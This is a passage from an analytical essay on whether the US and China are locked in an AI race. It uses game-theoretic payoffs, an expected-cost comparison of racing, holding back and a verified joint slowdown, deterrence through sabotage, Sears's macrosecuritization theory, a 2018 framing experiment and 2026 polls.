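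They don't recommend stopping alone, either. In their example, the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds one, an outcome it considers equally bad. They accept that a government concerned with its own survival would go ahead on those numbers, but they argue that both governments would prefer that neither did.

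That makes the race an assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the state that cooperates, but the argument requires it to go to the defector.) With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Even quite poor inspections could therefore give a state enough confidence to cooperate.

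Aschenbrenner disagrees about how much a state could gain by cheating. He argues that the arms treaties of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build more would have changed little. If neither side had warheads, or if the technology were changing fast, a secret programme could give one side a decisive advantage. He thinks the same is true of AI.

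Whether he is right depends on what a cheating government expects to happen. A government will be tempted to build superintelligence in secret if it expects to control it, but not if it expects to lose control of it or be bombed. So the two sides disagree about how dangerous AI is as well as about whether rivals keep their word.

Katzke and Futerman's optimism about inspection also looks a little dated. They expected a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI and play little part in the economy, making it easier to monitor without exposing other secrets. But by late 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence were selling earlier versions of the same technology to the public. Inspectors could still count chips and data centres, but would find it harder to tell which were serving customers and which were being used to build something more dangerous.

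### A worked comparison

The argument about a rival's lead is easier to judge with numbers, though the ones used here are invented. A catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control, counts as a harm of 1, and a rival's dominance counts as a harm of 0.4. The expected harm of a policy is the chance of catastrophe plus 0.4 times the chance that the rival dominates and there is no catastrophe.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of rival dominance if there is no catastrophe | Expected cost |
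|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back alone | 10% | 80% | 0.388 |
| Race | 25% | 30% | 0.340 |
| Race, with a higher risk | 35% | 30% | 0.428 |
| Verified joint slowdown | 5% | 30% | 0.164 |

For holding back alone, the sum is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.388. On the first estimate of its risk, racing is less bad than holding back alone, even though it makes catastrophe two and a half times as likely. On the second estimate, it is worse. The two options are equally bad when racing carries a risk of about 30%, and nobody can measure that risk well enough to say confidently whether it is higher or lower. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* bases its figure of 15% partly on a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, but they were giving opinions about a technology that didn't exist yet.

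The answer is just as sensitive to the disputed premises. Keep racing's risk at 25% and change one other number at a time:

- If rival dominance costs less than about 0.3, holding back alone is better. Someone who thinks American dominance would also be dangerous may well put the difference that low.
- If the rival has less than a two-thirds chance of dominating when one's own country holds back, holding back is better. This could be true if China isn't aiming at superintelligence, or if no lead is ever decisive.
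- If racing cuts the chance of rival dominance only to 50%, because spies and imitators soon erode the lead, racing costs 0.4 and holding back is slightly better.

None of these changes is extreme. A well-informed official could recommend either policy without making a mistake in reasoning, which may be why the debate has gone on so long.

The joint slowdown has less than half the expected loss of any other option in the table. With the same chance of rival dominance as racing, it is better whenever its risk of catastrophe is lower. The case for it therefore doesn't depend on settling the dispute about that risk.

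But a joint slowdown may not be possible. Before the September 2026 summit, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts thought Trump and Xi were unlikely to agree to one and that both leaders seemed uninterested. They did not agree to one. An American who thinks a joint slowdown is ruled out is left comparing 0.388 with 0.34.

A joint slowdown could be worth attempting even if it was likely to fail. If failure leaves a country no worse off than if it had held back alone, the attempt beats racing as long as its chance of success is better than one in five. If the country discovers the rival's cheating too late and the loss from failure is 0.5, the chance of success has to be nearly one in two. Good inspection limits that loss, so it makes an agreement worth trying as well as easier to keep.

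### Deterrence through sabotage

Rivals might also hold each other back without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a world in which states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. A state that tried would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks, before it succeeded. Fear of a rival, which usually pushes states to speed up, would then give each of them a reason not to get too far ahead.

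In the two-state model's prisoner's dilemma, a state that accelerates alone ends up 1 point better off than if both hold back. Suppose successful sabotage leaves it 1 point worse off instead, because it has wasted its investment. The threat of sabotage then deters it if sabotage is more likely than not to succeed. But rivals have to notice the project before they can stop it. If they have a 60% chance of noticing it and a 60% chance of stopping it once they do, they succeed only 36% of the time, and the state goes ahead.

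A rival's superintelligence project is hard to notice. Satellites can spot large data centres but not new algorithms, and much of the progress towards superintelligence could come from better algorithms running on the same chips. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of a system's abilities are often wrong.

Rivals would also need to decide what counts as a bid for dominance. This is harder to identify than a missile launch because AI companies improve their models every few months, increasingly with AI's help. If states set the threshold low, they would be threatening to attack ordinary commercial research, but if they set it high, they might have only weeks to act. If they set no explicit threshold, a state could do something its rivals considered a bid for dominance without knowing they would see it that way.

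An attack could also start a war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, which makes the threat less believable. But they think a government might take that risk, as Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage. A cyberattack would be less provocative than a bomb, but it might not work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticize the idea in "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

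Even successful deterrence would solve only part of the problem. States watching for a rival that was trying to dominate them might ignore a careless project that posed no military threat but could still escape control. Fear of sabotage would also encourage governments to hide their data centres or spread them out, which would make them harder to inspect.

Katzke and Futerman hope that the prospect of war would help enforce a treaty. The same fear could deter rivals without a treaty, but they would need a shared understanding of what was forbidden and a reliable way to detect violations. With both, they would already have much of what they need to verify a joint slowdown.

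## Does describing a threat differently change the response?

American and Chinese officials have described AI both as a prize in a contest and as a danger to everyone. People who want joint restriction often hope that more talk of a common danger would make it more likely. This would work only if descriptions influence policy. Changing the words will achieve little if leaders decide first and then choose words to suit the decision.

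### Nathan Sears's theory

Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied why macrosecuritization fails, thought that how a threat is described matters a great deal. His doctoral dissertation examined why states so often fail to act against dangers that could destroy civilisation. Its abstract, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, treats rivalry between great powers as central to the explanation.

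According to Sears, there are two competing ways to describe a common danger. One is as a threat to humanity, which states should act against together. The other is as a reason to protect the nation, usually from a rival, by building up the state's own power. No world government exists to choose between them, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Joint action becomes possible if they settle on the first description, but it fails if the second prevails, because fear of "the Other" then outweighs fear of the common danger.

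He argues that three conditions decide which account prevails:

- how stable the balance of power between states is
- how much influence the people promoting each account have at home, and what their interests are
- what political leaders believe about the threat

Sears reviewed ten attempts to get governments to treat something as a threat to humanity. Four at least partly succeeded: those on the ozone hole, biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, and nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun. The attempts to put atomic energy under international control and to ban nuclear weapons failed, as did those on global warming, the "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI.

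Sears studied three cases in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. The first two make a useful comparison because the same two rivals failed to agree on atomic energy but signed a treaty on biological weapons. The AI case is weaker evidence because it was still open when Sears finished, before the Bletchley summit. At that time, few heads of government had said anything about losing control of AI.

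### Which came first, the words or the policy?

Sears's definition of failure makes his theory hard to test. He counts a macrosecuritization as a failure when someone with standing presents something as a danger to humanity and states don't do enough to remove it. Researchers therefore need evidence other than the states' actions, such as private minutes or letters, to show which account of the danger prevailed. Without that evidence, the theory amounts to saying that states didn't act together because they didn't want to.

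The first of his three conditions, an unstable balance of power, can make leaders talk about their rival and also give them a good reason to build the weapon. In that case, the talk and the policy have the same cause, and the talk may have no effect of its own on the policy.

Public language can also mislead. Someone who read only Nixon's speech renouncing biological weapons, and not his advisers' strategic reasons, would conclude that he acted mainly out of concern for humanity.

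Haydn Belfield, an existential risk researcher at Cambridge who knew Sears, admired his work but disputed some of the cases. In *Nathan Sears* (2023), Belfield asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, given how extensively the Soviet Union cheated. If it shouldn't, both of the cases Sears completed in depth are failures, and most of the contrast between them disappears.

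Belfield also cites the limits on missile defences as an excellent example of agreement between great powers. The two governments accepted those limits largely for reasons of national security. This fits the theory poorly, because it shows that thinking about the nation first doesn't always rule out joint restriction.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far, and they call the existing explanations ad hoc. Sears, by contrast, counted nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter as successes. Because there are only ten cases, reclassifying two or three of them changes the pattern.

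Scholars of rhetoric writing on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, complained that securitization theory remained underdeveloped and took too little account of the politics of persuasion. The theory describes what happens when an audience accepts a claim about survival, but it is much less clear about why one speaker persuades an audience and another with an equally good case doesn't.

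### Can talk of a race start one?

Critics have used Sears's theory against Leopold Aschenbrenner. His "Situational Awareness" mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. It uses "existential" seven times, three times about a race with China and only once clearly about the danger AI itself poses to humanity.

The critics think this language could help create the race it describes. A government project on the scale Aschenbrenner expects would be so expensive that Washington would fund it only if officials believed national survival was at stake. Persuading them of that would therefore bring superintelligence closer and give China a project to race against. Without the project, progress would be slower and a pause would mean giving up less.

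They also doubt that a government that raced out of fear would spend its lead on safety. The United States began its atomic bomb project because it feared a German bomb, and continued after learning that the German effort had failed. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but the United States was ahead.

The two-state model can help show when talk of a race would be self-fulfilling. Such talk makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where a state's best choice doesn't depend on what it expects its rival to do. It can make a difference in the assurance game, where the best choice does depend on that expectation. In the earlier example, restraint was the better choice if a state put the chance of its rival's restraint above two-thirds. Suppose Chinese leaders put that chance at 70%, and a speech about American dominance lowers it to 60%.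 They would then do better to accelerate, although nothing about the technology or the balance of power has changed. So the critics' argument holds only if AI is something like an assurance game.

Describing a threat differently can matter in the prisoner's dilemma too, if it changes how much a government values a lead. If the threshold for accelerating is 3, as in the earlier example, an adviser could reverse a president's decision by lowering that value from 4 to 2.5, but lowering it from 10 to 8.5 would not change the decision. In this model, descriptions have the most influence when the decision is already close.

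More moderate critics accept that AI is now a security issue but want governments to specify more exactly which parts of it are. A government might treat the open release of dangerous models, or the use of AI in weapons, as a security issue without treating every advance in AI that way. These critics think the United States can keep its export controls and still cooperate with China, but they worry that talk of dominance pushes China to develop AI separately and less safely.

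Nina Tannenwald's work on what she calls the nuclear taboo gives some support to the idea that describing a threat differently can change the response. American leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons in Korea in 1953. In the Gulf War of 1991 they did not, although small ones might have been militarily useful. Tannenwald attributes the change largely to a growing belief that using them was unacceptable. If she is right, a shared description of nuclear weapons did restrain a great power, but it took decades to form. Other explanations are possible, since by 1991 the United States could destroy an army without nuclear weapons and had more to lose by breaking the precedent of not using them.

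Sceptics reply that military and economic incentives may do at least as much as rhetoric to make AI a security issue. Armed forces would be very unlikely to ignore a technology that can find software weaknesses and direct drones, however people described it.

### When a technology is already in use

A second explanation for failed restraint gives less weight to rivalry. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears and examines how states came to adopt nuclear weapons and why they have kept them.

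Part of its answer is that people disagreed at the start. In the 1940s leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, or even a world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built alliances, armed forces and military plans around the bomb, which made it hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

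The rest of the answer is who gets the benefits and who bears the risk. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major war less frequent but far more destructive if it comes. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. A president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4%, which may seem worth taking to keep the peace. Over a century the risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Each generation can make the same calculation and leave most of the danger to later ones.

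Few leaders or voters make this calculation consciously. Surveys since the Cold War have found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as distant and thought they could do nothing about it. These people already believed the danger was real, which suggests that describing it vividly would not be enough to change their response.

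Sears's theory and *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* lead to different expectations about what happens when a rivalry fades. States should then give up the dangerous technology if rivalry was the main obstacle, but keep it if the main obstacle was lock-in. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia scrapped most of their warheads but kept thousands each, and Britain and France, which are allies, kept theirs too. The cuts fit Sears's theory and the remaining arsenals fit lock-in, although distrust between Washington and Moscow never fully went away.

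The article's argument may apply to AI, but less neatly. People often imagine that superintelligence will be dangerous only until developers learn to make it safe, whereas nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist. If controlling AI turns out to need constant work, as fighting disease does, AI would be more like nuclear weapons. Each new model might bring a small risk and a large profit, so there might never be an obvious moment to stop.

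Even a widely used technology can be abandoned. CFCs were in millions of refrigerators before anyone knew they harmed ozone, and governments still got rid of them. Owners could keep food cold with something else, whereas a government that gives up nuclear weapons has no equally frightening replacement. For AI, much may depend on whether companies can offer most of the benefits without the most dangerous systems.

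### An experiment from 2018

Historical cases can't separate the effect of how a threat is described from the effect of the circumstances, but an experiment can, at least for ordinary citizens. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested several messages on 2,000 American adults. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

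All participants first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group of 510 people read nothing else. Three other groups of about 500 people also read a further message. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* reproduces the texts.

The nationalist message was about keeping American AI ahead of China's, and quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The arms-race-risk message was about both countries rushing to deploy military AI that they couldn't fully understand or control. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity message repeated the warning about rushed deployment word for word, but ended with Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could be the worst event in the history of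 civilisation and his hope that researchers could use it for the good of the world.

Participants then gave their opinion of two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

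| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Arms-race risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the arms-race-risk message had a clear effect, and only on the first statement, where support for military investment fell from 49% to 46%. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the same study, puts the drop at 27%. That figure seems to refer to the average answer on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Based on the published shares, the average fell from about 0.61 to 0.45, a drop of 27% from the original average but only about 4% of the length of the scale. Zhang and Dafoe call the effect slight.

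The result may also be partly luck. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons with the control group. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test about a quarter of the time. The common-humanity message is another reason for doubt, because it differed from the successful message only in its quotation. If the effect was real, Musk's words probably caused it, perhaps because he named war as a consequence of competing.

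Every group that read about AI as a danger also read about a race, so the experiment didn't test a description of AI as purely a technology threat. Participants also answered within minutes of reading, and the results don't show whether they would think the same a month later. Presidents hear from generals, companies and intelligence agencies every day, so a paragraph that barely sways a member of the public is unlikely to sway them, though repeated warnings from a trusted adviser might.

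The most useful result may be that people didn't treat the two policies as alternatives. The correlation between answers to the two statements was only −0.05, so a person's view of military investment barely predicted their view of cooperation. Among people who had read the arms-race-risk message, the correlation was −0.12, still very weak, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

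### What American voters wanted in 2026

Later polls also found that voters wanted both stricter AI rules and an American lead over China. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research questioned 2,702 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans supported such rules than opposed them, though support was higher among Democrats. Yet in a March 2025 survey by the same firm, majorities wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's AI as well as have stricter rules at home.

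Swartz concludes that voters care about both safety and keeping the lead, but choose safety when they have to pick one. The choice was between unilateral restraint and avoiding a "potential" loss of the lead, which is a harder test than asking about joint restrictions that would also bind China. But a "potential" loss is easy to accept in a survey, and voters might answer differently after a Chinese cyberattack.

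For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. Of these, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% said it was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. The age gap was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving one of those answers and 26% of those under 30.

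Another survey, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, presents the public as more competitive. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because 77% of respondents in Pew Research Center's poll thought American leadership was at least somewhat important. A politician could use these polls to argue either that Americans want to win the race or that they don't care very much.

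In the June poll, 36% of people thought China was ahead in AI and 12% thought the United States was, although tests of released models put American companies several months ahead. Most voters in the Change Research poll still supported new rules, which suggests that fear of falling behind doesn't automatically lead people to demand speed. The race argument may work better on officials than on voters, or officials may have other reasons for preferring speed.

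### When leaders choose the words

A leader who has already chosen a policy can look for a description of the threat that will win support for it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations do this when they use a supposed arms race and speculative talk of extinction to justify lower safety standards for military AI than engineers would accept in other dangerous systems.

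Khlaaf and Myers West's main comparison is with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. During a real arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in everyday life. He thought experts should measure risks and leave elected governments to decide how much was acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that rivalry didn't force the United States to abandon careful standards then and doesn't now.

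The comparison makes Cold War policy look slightly better than it was. Starr's limit applied to civilian power stations. The same government exposed its citizens to fallout when it thought weapons tests were necessary, so rivalry did lower its standards in the areas that mattered most to the military. But the paper is right that a company gains from the race argument whether or not the argument is true. The suspicion of extinction talk in the paper is close to Hobson and Corry's worry about who speaks for humanity.

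Describing a technology as apocalyptic does not reliably lead to a ban. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people talk about military AI and nuclear weapons, finds that visions of catastrophe are increasingly associated with efforts to manage the risks and stop the weapons from spreading, and less with disarmament or preventive bans. A government that believes a technology could end the world may decide that it should be the one to control that technology.

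Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish the language of threats, which names an adversary and calls for urgent action, from the language of risks, which describes possible harms and calls for precautions. They found that American government departments and agencies appeared to choose between the two partly according to their roles. A State Department statement on AI used neither. We would expect this variation if institutions choose descriptions that suit their work, although a department that gains influence could then spread its language to the others.

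The change of government in January 2025 is a poor test of whether language affects policy, because the officials changed along with the language. Trump's officials talked much more about winning and much less about risk than Biden's had. Trump quickly revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety, as one would expect if language mattered, but the new officials had opposed regulation all along. Chip policy moved in the opposite direction to the language in 2025, when sales of Nvidia chips to China resumed even as officials talked more about a race.

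Better evidence would come from a leader who first described the threat differently and then changed policy, while the rivalry and the technology stayed much the same. Scott Bessent's record in 2026 doesn't provide it. He gave his direst warning about a Chinese victory less than two weeks before he proposed the incident channel, so his language didn't stop him from seeking cooperation on a shared danger. It may even have helped him at home by making it harder to accuse him of being soft on China.
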